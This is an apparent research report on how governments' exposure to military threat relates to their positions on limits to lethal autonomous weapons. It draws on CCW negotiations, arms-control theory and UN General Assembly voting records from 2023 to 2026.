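# How Threat Exposure Shapes State Positions on Limits to Autonomous Weapons

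## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and what divides governments

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots"; the UN term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Governments have discussed since 2014 whether to agree limits on them, from modest restrictions on use to a total ban. Most of these talks have been in Geneva, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A majority of governments now favours legally binding rules, but several of the strongest military powers do not, and under the treaty's procedure a single objection can stop a decision.

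### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual example is the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM. The UN and others have reported that in 2020 Kargu-2 drones may have hunted down and killed fighters of the Libyan National Army, one side in Libya's civil war. Whether the drones did so on their own has not been settled. Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that it remains unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed people on a battlefield, and that states and manufacturers avoid taking a position on the reported cases.

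Part of the trouble is that autonomy comes in degrees. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" when they must approve each use of lethal force, "on the loop" when they watch and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after activation. One drone may offer more than one of these settings. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, since a weapon can follow a fixed sequence of preset rules.

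Any limit on autonomous weapons needs a definition of them, and the Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"), which negotiates text under the CCW, spent much of three years looking for one. Its provisional draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if a human had set the parameters for its targets, or if its user meant only to injure people or destroy objects.

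In September 2026 the group agreed on a final version, in paragraph 25 of its report. It is a "working characterization", so governments can change it later. The core is the same, and the key words are "is capable of". According to a UN machine transcript of the last day's session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the group understood these words to refer to what a system can do, regardless of the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered and rejected proposals to base the definition on purpose.

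The paragraph also exempts attacks on a specific target or group of targets that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves. A missile that homes in on a particular tank column its crew has identified falls outside the definition, but a drone sent to look for tanks in a district and choose which ones to hit falls inside it. According to the transcripts of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate objected that the exception leaves a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther the weapon travels. Brazil proposed wording to deal with time and place. The line between a guided missile and an autonomous weapon therefore depends on negotiation as well as engineering, and a government's view of "autonomous weapons" depends partly on which of its own weapons it thinks the term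 covers.

### Two forums with different rules

The CCW, opened for signature in 1981, consists of general provisions and separate protocols on particular weapons. One protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had made regular use of them. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons often cite that precedent, and they originally sought a sixth protocol.

The treaty's 128 parties include all the major military powers. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, presents this as an important difference from some other weapons treaties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block any proposal, from the wording of a report to the opening of treaty negotiations.

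A new protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, so a government that disliked one could stay out. The veto also lets that government prevent other states from making a protocol under the CCW, which would have the standing of a rule from that forum.

Consensus also hides what states think, because a delegation can let a text pass while disliking most of it. Türkiye did roughly this in September 2026, when its delegate told the expert group that it was ready to join consensus on the report and, in the same statement, rejected the report as a step towards a binding instrument. The agreement of 128 states to a text is therefore weak evidence of what any one of them wants.

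Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly in New York can adopt a resolution by majority, whoever objects. All 193 UN members have a seat there, including the many that never joined the CCW. Nigeria, for example, attended the CCW's September session as an observer, able to speak but not vote. A resolution on autonomous weapons goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. It creates no legal obligation. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, is typical. It called upon the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft "with a view to future negotiations", but they were free to ignore it. The votes are recorded by country, however, which makes them much better evidence of where governments stand.

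### What governments disagree about

The longest-running dispute is about legal form. An earlier chair's summary, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, sets out four options:

- a binding instrument, that is, a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations;
- a political declaration of principles such as human control;
- a technical document that compiles existing law and good practice;
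- no new legal measures, on the view that existing law is enough.

The existing law is international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. Everyone in the talks accepts that these rules apply to autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that, because the rules already apply, his government saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

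Governments also disagree about what the rules should contain. Campaigners, and later some states, first asked for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Most current proposals instead take a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit systems that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest.

The first tier of the December 2025 draft would prohibit states from using systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature, or have effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second tier sets conditions for all other systems. A human must exercise judgement and control suited to the context. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. They should be able to switch the system off in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human,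 for instance by learning as it operates.

On paper, the first tier would ask little of governments, because it mostly repeats what humanitarian law already forbids. The second tier covers weapons that armies expect to use. A limit on how long and how far a drone may search for targets would be most restrictive where the enemy jams radio links, which is also where the drone's owner most wants it to act alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross would go further than either tier of the draft. In a working paper for the September session (ICRC, 2026), it recommended prohibiting autonomous systems designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature.

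The final report of September 2026 keeps prohibitions and conditions on use, but in reduced form. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text drops references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to the predictability and reliability of systems. It also narrows the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law alone. In another of the UN transcripts, France's delegate reminded colleagues that the result is only a collection of elements from which governments could one day make a treaty.

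Governments also disagree about where to negotiate. Russia holds that the CCW is the best platform and that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and the United Kingdom calls it "uniquely suited" to the task. Creutz points out that keeping the matter in the CCW lets the great powers delay what the majority wants. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate through the General Assembly or in a conference of their own. A separate conference produced a strong treaty on anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never ratified it. Leaving the CCW could therefore lead to stronger rules on autonomous weapons, but the leading military powers probably would not join, while they might accept weaker rules negotiated within it.

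### From 2014 to the Review Conference of 2026

- **2014.** CCW parties begin informal expert meetings. A year earlier Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had urged states to halt development until they had discussed the matter.
- **2016–2017.** The parties set up the expert group in 2016, and it starts work the following year.
- **2019.** The group settles on a list of guiding principles, eleven in all, which Creutz summarises. One holds that humans remain accountable because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
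- **2023.** The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asks governments to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. The General Assembly holds its first vote on the subject. The CCW's parties instruct the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument", by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that postpones the argument over binding force.
- **September 2025.** A group of 42 states declares itself ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, a moment that Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) counts among the session's highlights.
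- **September 2026.** After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopts its final report and passes the decision on what comes next to the Review Conference, the meeting at which CCW parties take stock of the treaty.
- **November 2026.** The Review Conference ends on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years developing new rules, which leaves open whether those rules will be binding, as a Reuters dispatch in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) describes it.

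### How many governments stand where

The most widely used tally of government positions on a binding instrument comes from Automated Decision Research, which tracks what each government has said. *The Political Landscape* (2025) gives its most recent available totals, which date from April 2025 and cover 195 countries, with 129 in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided. Automated Decision Research is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups that campaigns for a treaty and publishes the research arm's work, such as *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The campaign has an interest in a high count in favour, and some of the sorting takes judgement, but the figures are still usable because the statements behind them are public.

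Some governments' positions are hard to classify. *The Political Landscape* cites China in its survey of support for regulation because China has expressed the hope of negotiating a binding instrument once states agree on a definition. Creutz reads much the same position as a vague promise for when "conditions are mature". Türkiye is not among the twelve opponents, yet in September 2026 its delegate described opposition to a binding instrument as Türkiye's consistent position. Declarations by blocs add to the difficulty. The African Group spoke for 54 states when it called for urgent negotiations in 2018, but some of those governments may have said little themselves.

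Other counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch reported in September 2026 that 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. This number is likely to be smaller than the number of states that favor a treaty in principle, because supporting negotiations is a stronger commitment. By November, Reuters put the number of countries backing binding rules within a short time at around 100.

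The twelve opponents in the April 2025 tally were Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of them border an enemy or a feared neighbour. Poland and Estonia border Russia, the two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty, and Israel and India have fought repeated wars with neighbours. But governments under threat do not always refuse limits on weapons they may need. Pakistan, whose main rival is India, has called for a legal instrument with prohibitions. The opponents also have more in common than exposure to threat. Most are allies or close partners of the United States, and several have large arms industries. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith 2026), a study of the bargaining in the CCW, emphasizes power. It finds that several great powers consistently oppose new rules, while weaker states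 form coalitions to make up for their weakness.

The question is whether threat exposure predicts a government's position on limits to autonomous weapons, and if so in which direction. Threat exposure is how likely a state is to face armed attack, which researchers estimate from factors such as its rivalries, past disputes, borders and current wars. The direction is not obvious. Bangladesh's delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that arms control is seldom an act of goodwill: "States constrain weapons when doing so serves their security better than retaining them." Bangladesh concluded that negotiations should start at once, but a government that expects an invasion could accept the same reasoning and vote against starting them.

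## Why a threat could push a government either way

An agreed limit on a weapon restrains the government that accepts it and, if it works, that government's enemy as well. A government that fears attack therefore has both more to lose and more to gain from a limit than a safe one does. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether the potential loss or the potential gain matters more. Most of them were writing about battleships or nuclear missiles, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a drone that picks its own targets.

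### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that because no world authority can enforce agreements between states, two governments that are both content with things as they are can still end up in an arms race. Each must allow for the chance that the other will arm. The problem is worse when the steps that protect one state endanger another, which scholars call the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a big navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the same ships could raid the German coast and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany started building a powerful fleet of its own, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be meant for attack.

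When two states decide whether to arm, both may hold back, both may arm, or one may arm while the other holds back. Robert Jervis argues in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" that the fear of being the one that held back drives the dilemma most. The strength of that fear depends on how much harm a state can survive. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent and wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, because it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's plans were plain.

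Fear can also keep a government from noticing that mutual restraint is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

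This suggests that the most exposed governments will be the hardest to persuade to accept any limit. But anything that makes a betrayal less damaging or less likely should make them easier to persuade. Inspection helps because it gives warning of cheating. Splitting a large bargain into small steps helps because nobody loses much if the other side cheats on one.

Governments in similar danger can also judge it differently. In the years after the First World War, France saw Germany as a serious threat and kept a large army, while Britain believed that conciliation could turn Germany into a satisfied neighbour. Jervis did not consider either attitude right in general. French policy may have increased hostility in the 1920s, and British policy would have suited a satisfied Germany but failed disastrously with Hitler. Measuring threat exposure by counting disputes or hostile borders leaves out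 these differences in judgment.

### Telling defence from offence

How bad the dilemma gets depends on whether weapons make it easier to take territory or to hold it, and on whether observers can distinguish the forces a state needs to hold its own land from those it would need to take someone else's. Where attack is easier and offensive and defensive forces look alike, peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to this, mainly because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage, a belief that trench warfare proved wrong. Where defence is easier and defensive forces are recognisable, a state can protect itself without alarming anybody. Most periods of history fall in between, with defence somewhat easier but hard to tell from attack.

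If observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and no government wants to expand, the obvious treaty is a ban on weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Governments have rarely managed to agree on one. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction was hopeless, since a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that no clean definition exists but thought that comparing weapons often works. Forts and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but cannot be used to invade. Weapons that depend on surprise almost always favour the attacker. Most delegations at the interwar talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery would be especially useful to an attacker.

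Even a peaceful state may want weapons for attack. It may find defence too expensive to rely on, it may have to retake land it lost at the start of a war, or it may have promised to strike if an enemy attacks a third country. These reasons matter most to states that are exposed to threats or have allies to protect.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, later narrowed the conditions under which states can escape the dilemma. He concluded that they can show peaceful motives without endangering themselves only where offence and defence differ and neither has the advantage. If defence has a clear advantage, every state has reason to adopt defensive weapons, so owning them is little evidence of a state's intentions.

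### The arms control paradox

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control is either impossible or unimportant, because states hostile enough to need it cannot agree on it, and states friendly enough to agree on it do not need it. He called this the arms control paradox. The antagonism that makes a treaty desirable, he wrote, "is the very reason why arms control must fail" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*).

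Gray thought that a country's political relations and its strategic culture, the habits of thought about war it has built up over centuries, decide what it wants its weapons for, and that negotiators cannot change either. His evidence came from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the American and Soviet nuclear talks that began in 1969. According to Payne, the nuclear talks largely failed to move Soviet forces in the direction Washington wanted until the Soviet Union collapsed, and they had little or nothing to do with the collapse.

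Michaela Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) brings the case up to the present. It was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that Payne co-founded and that is critical of arms control. Dodge argues that the United States strictly complies with its treaties while its adversaries ignore them once they become inconvenient, and that those adversaries use negotiations to restrain the American weapons that worry them most. Her second claim weakens the view that threatened states reject limits. If Moscow wants talks in order to restrain American weapons, then hostile states have something to gain from limits and a reason to call for them, sincerely or not.

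Gray's paradox is also a claim about whether treaties come about and work, not about the positions governments take. A treaty between two enemies fails if either refuses, even if the other strongly supports it. His argument could therefore be right about whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would succeed and still be a poor guide to how a threatened state votes.

Others dispute the pessimism itself. In a later essay, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis wrote that the basic postulate of arms control is that even hostile states almost always share important military interests, since both can lose a war. Even in the Second World War, the two sides refrained from using poison gas. He conceded, though, that arms control made unprecedented progress just as the Soviet system was liberalising, which is about what Gray would have expected. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences'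 *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* takes a middle view, in which better relations make restraint easier and pursuing restraint can improve relations.

Historical cases do not settle the question, because the same treaty can be used to support every side. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Jervis considers this a rare case in which two rivals both gained security, because Japan's fleet was strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to win far from them. Gray thinks the treaty reflected the good relations of the time. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on why states negotiate limits, argues that the United States and Britain imposed the ratio for their own advantage, and that Japan later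 sought an advantage by cheating. All three explanations may be correct.

### Binding the rival

Many realists, who explain what states do mainly by their search for security, have held that a threat makes a government oppose limits on weapons. Charles Glaser, starting from the same premises, disagreed in 1994. He argued that more weapons are only one way for a threatened state to become safer, and that it sometimes does better to press for restrictions that avoid an arms race, depending on how offensive and defensive weapons compare.

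Tobias Risse's doctoral dissertation, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), builds on Glaser's point. He defines an external threat as an interstate rivalry, a lasting hostile relationship in which two states prepare for possible war with each other. Such a rivalry gives a state more to lose from limits, because it needs more weapons, but also more to gain, because it has more reason to keep weapons from its rival. Risse expected the two effects to cancel out on average.

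A treaty can still benefit a threatened state if its rival refuses to sign, because other states may put pressure on the rival and norms may spread. Some treaties, such as the Arms Trade Treaty, also affect buyers that never joined, because they restrict what members may export. A government can support limits while it arms. South Korea has backed arms control as a way to reduce the threat from North Korea while modernising its forces. Iran has campaigned for nuclear disarmament while exploring a nuclear option of its own.

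The theory doesn't require the two effects to be equal; that is an assumption. If statistics showed no average difference between threatened and safe states, this could mean that threats hardly matter, rather than that the two effects cancel out. Risse's more distinctive claim is that a treaty tends to leave the major powers freer than everyone else, because they can influence who takes part in negotiations, steer the bargaining and put pressure on other governments. The major powers in this research are China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows five major powers to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. During the negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty, other governments met many American demands to secure American support.

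A smaller state whose rival is a major power therefore gets most of the disadvantages of a limit and few of the benefits, so it should be less willing to support one. Two major powers that face each other can block each other's attempts to change the text in their own favor, so rivalry should barely change their positions. The changes that Russia and the United States obtained in the expert group's report of September 2026 are consistent with this argument, although under a consensus rule any sufficiently stubborn party could have obtained changes too.

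In a civil war, limits on weapons restrain a government more than its enemy, because rebels do not sign treaties and many buy their weapons illegally. On military grounds alone, one would expect such a government to object. Risse expected these governments to support limits on conventional weapons, because a country with many weapons has longer and deadlier wars, and its economy and public health suffer. Colombia, after decades of civil war, wanted a comprehensive Arms Trade Treaty, and Sudan, which had many landmines, supported the ban on them. But Syria opposed the Arms Trade Treaty, fearing that exporters would stop supplying it. It is less clear that Risse's argument applies to autonomous weapons, because the rules under discussion in Geneva mostly concern how armies use such systems and would do little to keep cheap drones away from rebels.

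### A worked example

A small calculation makes it easier to see where these arguments part company. It is this report's own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a government compares a world with a limit on some weapon to a world without one. Let p be the chance that the limit really binds the rival, B the gain from the rival's restraint, C the capability the government gives up, and L the added loss if the limit binds only the government itself. The government should back the limit if

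pB − C − (1 − p)L > 0.

A government that supports the limit loses C in any case, gains B if the rival complies, and loses a further L if the rival does not. Support is worthwhile only if p, the chance that the rival complies, exceeds (C + L) / (B + L). With B = 10, C = 4 and L = 6, this break-even chance is 10/16, or 0.625, so a government should support the limit if it puts the chance of compliance at 70%, but not if it puts it at 60%.

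Now suppose that the threat grows.

| Case | B | C | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.625 |
| All three grow by half | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0.625 |
| B and L grow by half, C does not | 15 | 4 | 9 | 0.54 |
| B and L grow by half, C doubles | 15 | 8 | 9 | 0.71 |

If the threat multiplies everything by 1.5, the break-even chance stays the same, but the government cares more about the outcome. The limit's value rises from 2.8 to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and falls from −2 to −3 at p = 0.5. Threatened governments might therefore be among both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of limits, while their average position stays in the middle. This is one way the effects of threat could cancel out, as Risse expected.

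A threat changes the answer only if it alters p or the ratio of costs to benefits. If B and L rise and the state has no more to give up than before, as in the third row, it can support limits with less confidence in its rival. Glaser had this kind of case in mind. If the threat makes the weapon far more valuable to the state, as in the fourth row, the state needs more confidence in its rival.

Gray's argument depends mostly on changes in p. Suppose a government put p at 0.65 in calmer years and narrowly favoured a limit. The rivalry then worsens, B and L grow as in the third row, and the break-even chance drops to 0.54. But the same hostility makes the government think its rival is more likely to cheat, and p falls to 0.5. The government now opposes the limit, even though the limit would be worth more to it than before if the rival complied. A smaller state facing a major power is in a similar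 position, since it has to assume that the text will leave its rival largely free.

The formula applies only where a government's support for a limit helps get its rival to accept it too, because the government would do best if only its rival accepted the limit. The formula also covers only decisions to accept a limit. A General Assembly resolution binds nobody, so a government gives up almost no capability by voting for one and may do so without making this calculation.

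### What autonomy changes

Large weapons are hard to hide, which helps treaties that limit them. A battleship takes years to build, and satellites can count missile silos. When Jervis argued that peaceful states would get warning of an attack, he assumed that a state cannot disguise its purchases of offensive weapons and needs a fair amount of time to make them. Neither assumption holds for autonomy, which a state can develop quickly and in secret.

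A drone that waits for an operator's approval may have the same airframe, camera and processor as one that does not, and differ only in its software. An inspector would therefore learn little from examining the machine. Armies have good reason to refuse inspectors access to the code, because it shows how the drone recognises targets, which an enemy needs to know to fool it. Even if inspectors could read the code, a state could install different code after they left.

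Breaches during use are hardly easier to detect. Wreckage may not show whether a human approved the strike, and the suspected side holds the records that could settle the question. Six years later, nobody has established whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya chose their own targets. The expert group's working characterization is based on what a system can do, so inspectors would not have to show that anyone had switched the autonomy on. But most of the proposed conditions concern a commander's judgement, or the time and area allowed for an operation, and these leave few traces outside the command post.

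All this lowers p for every government, probably most for those whose enemy is secretive or already breaks the laws of war. A limit can survive a low p if armies have little use for the weapon. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers provides for no inspections, but states were giving up a weapon that no army relied on, so C and L were small. With B at 10 and C and L at 1 each, the break-even p is only 0.18. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because many armies want them.

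The price of weapons also matters. After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, analysts noticed that $20,000 missiles could destroy $500,000 tanks. Jervis reports that this seemed to let peaceful states defend themselves cheaply and stay out of arms races, until closer study of the war cast doubt on the idea. Small drones give reason for similar hope and caution. A country that cannot afford an air force can afford thousands of drones, so limits on how they work would hurt it more than a rich country with other options. But its rival can buy them too, and drone workshops are easier to hide than shipyards.

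Jamming raises the value of autonomy further, because a drone that needs approval is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link. But the opponent's drones lose their links too, so jamming raises B along with C and may leave their ratio roughly unchanged.

A shortage of soldiers is more likely to turn a government against limits. If one person can launch or supervise many weapons, autonomy is worth most to the side with fewer people. A small country facing a large one then gives up more than it gains from a rule that treats the two alike, as in the last row of the table. A state whose rival is well ahead in autonomous weapons gains more than it gives up, because it has little to lose yet and much to fear.

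Autonomous weapons can be defensive or offensive. By the test of mobility, a fixed gun that fires automatically from a border post is defensive, while a drone that can cross the border and search for targets for hours is much less so. Limits on the duration and area of a search, like those in the December 2025 draft, would mostly restrict the long-range drone, so a threatened government that only wants to hold its territory might accept them. A government that had already lost land and meant to retake it would find them harder to accept. Autonomy could also take away a form of warning, because neighbours notice when an army calls people up, and an army that needs fewer people for an attack has fewer to call up beforehand.

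### What to expect from votes, allies and arms makers

None of these scholars was writing about autonomous weapons, so the expectations below are inferences from their reasoning. For votes and statements they differ a good deal:

- If the pessimistic reading of Gray is right, governments under threat will oppose limits or stay away from them, and a government whose danger grows will move towards opposition. Talks that include bitter enemies will produce nothing that restrains either.
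- If Jervis is right, the weapon matters. Exposed governments will resist rules that touch their short-range defences and be more open to rules on weapons that search far and long. They will also ask how anyone would check compliance.
- If Glaser is right, some threatened governments will be among the strongest supporters of a binding instrument, mainly those whose rivals are ahead of them in autonomous weapons.
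- If Risse is right, threatened and safe states will look alike on average. Smaller states with a major power as their rival will be less supportive than others, rivalry will make no difference among the major powers, and states in civil war will be more supportive if his argument about conventional arms extends this far.

A state that can count on its allies' help has less to fear from a rival's cheating, which lowers L, so by Jervis's reasoning it should accept limits more readily than a lone state in the same danger. An ally that has promised to help may need weapons that can reach the enemy's territory, which should make it less willing to accept limits. A simpler explanation, among those Risse reviews, is that states follow their allies' positions or give in to pressure from them. If so, a government far from any enemy should vote like its strongest ally, and should shift when that ally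 shifts, even if its own danger has not changed.

Arms makers are likely to oppose limits whether or not their country is threatened. Jervis thought cooperation was especially hard where a military-industrial complex gives a government its own reasons to want weapons. But cause and effect are hard to separate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that some critics think such industries grow in response to existing conflicts. Threatened countries often build large arms industries, so when one votes against limits, either the threat or the industry could explain its vote. Better evidence would come from a safe country that exports many weapons and opposes limits, or from a threatened country that opposes them but buys nearly all its weapons abroad.

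## General Assembly votes from 2023 to 2026

The UN General Assembly in New York is the only place where nearly all governments take a position on the same text about autonomous weapons on the same day. It has voted on one every year since 2023. Each year from 2023 to 2025, Austria and a group of co-sponsors put forward a resolution, the First Committee voted on it in early November, and the full Assembly, or plenary, voted on it in December. Delegations could vote yes or no, abstain, or stay away.

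### Totals and names

Each set of figures below gives the votes in favour, the votes against and the abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | Members not voting in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) | 26 |
| 79/62 | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) | 9 |
| 80/57 | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) | 16 |
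| 2026 text | 163 in favour (October 2026) | — | — |

The 2026 figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. It is seven higher than the committee figure for 2025, but it is a total without country names, so it does not show how any particular government voted.

The UN General Assembly published full roll calls for its plenary votes in 2023 and 2024. For the 2025 plenary vote, the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that voted against or abstained.

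| Plenary | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Six NATO members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Türkiye) and nine others (China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Ukraine) |
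| 2025 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

Russia and Belarus voted against every time, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained every time. Several of the states in the table face a serious threat of attack. But Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that many of the 2024 abstainers have also invested heavily in autonomous weapons, so arms programmes could explain these votes about as well as fear of attack could.

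Yes votes rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, although they fell by three among states that voted in both years. Human Rights Watch welcomed the 2024 total as a record and a sign of growing support, but the increase came from 17 states that had not voted in the 2023 plenary, which took place three days before Christmas. Among states that voted both times, four (Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates) moved to yes from a no or an abstention, and seven moved from yes to abstaining.

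The seven were Nicaragua, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. All but Nicaragua are either at war with Russia or NATO members close to that war, so the 2024 vote could be good evidence that threat turns governments against limits, depending on what they were voting on.

### What the Assembly asked for in each text

In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, the UN General Assembly stressed the urgency of the subject and put it on the next year's agenda. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others in a report, but proposed no limit on any weapon.

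Governments still argued, mostly about where the talks should happen. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) summarises the reasons delegations gave for their votes. India voted no because it thought a parallel process would duplicate the expert group's work. China abstained on similar grounds and complained that the drafters had confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Türkiye also abstained, because it considered the CCW the right forum and was worried that states still had no agreed definition. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about collecting views, since the CCW's parties had already given theirs.

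Russia objected to more than the forum. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons can play an important role in defence and against terrorists, and that his government opposed any binding instrument or moratorium.

Some states that voted yes shared the worry about the forum. The United States said it would not support a parallel process. Poland argued that other forums often lack the technical and diplomatic capacity for the subject and neglect the balance between humanitarian concerns and military necessity.

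The 2024 resolution did, in a mild form, what those governments had warned against. The UN General Assembly decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. The drafters tried to reassure supporters of the CCW by specifying that the meeting should support the expert group's mandate, take place after one of its sessions if possible, and include a briefing by its chair. The resolution also called on the group to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025. In the preamble, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for governments to conclude a binding instrument urgently, but it did not open negotiations on one. Human Rights Watch attributed this to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States.

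Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, but Austria and its co-sponsors did not ask for another round that autumn. Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), regretted that the new text only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying their form. The Assembly sent the main task back to the CCW's parties in Geneva, who were to complete their draft with a view to future negotiations. The preamble still mentioned the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument. The 2025 text was therefore stronger than its predecessor in hinting at negotiations but weaker on the New York track.

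### Votes on single paragraphs

Any delegation may ask for a separate vote on a paragraph. These votes give some idea of which words governments disliked. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, publishes the totals. In the 2024 plenary they included:

| Subject of the paragraph | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|
| Need for a "comprehensive and inclusive approach" | 152–0–9 |
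| Subject on next year's agenda | 150–2–8 |
| The Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument | 138–1–20 |
| Two days of consultations in New York | 134–3–21 |

About 160 states take part in paragraph votes, compared with 184 in the vote on the whole text, so yes totals in the table are not directly comparable with the 166 yes votes for the resolution. Abstentions can be compared within the table, and more than twice as many states abstained on New York and on the treaty calls as on the agenda item. The UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* lists the paragraphs put to separate votes. The list omits three paragraphs that nobody had contested, which urged states to take part in the expert group, told the group to finish its work and asked the CCW's parties to consider the Secretary-General's report.

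A year later, states still disagreed over the treaty language. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), 14 states abstained and five voted against the paragraph that ended "with a view to future negotiations", while only seven abstained on the resolution as a whole. Some governments evidently disliked the paragraph but voted for the resolution anyway.

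### The border and the 2024 vote

NATO members are convenient to compare because they share a principal adversary but are at very different distances from it. All 32 voted in the 2024 plenary. Twenty-six voted yes, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye abstained.

Nine members have a land border with Russia, Belarus or Ukraine: Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. Five of the nine (56%) abstained, compared with one of the other 23 members (4%). If the six abstentions had been distributed at random among the 32 members, the probability of five or more coming from border states would have been about 1 in 300.

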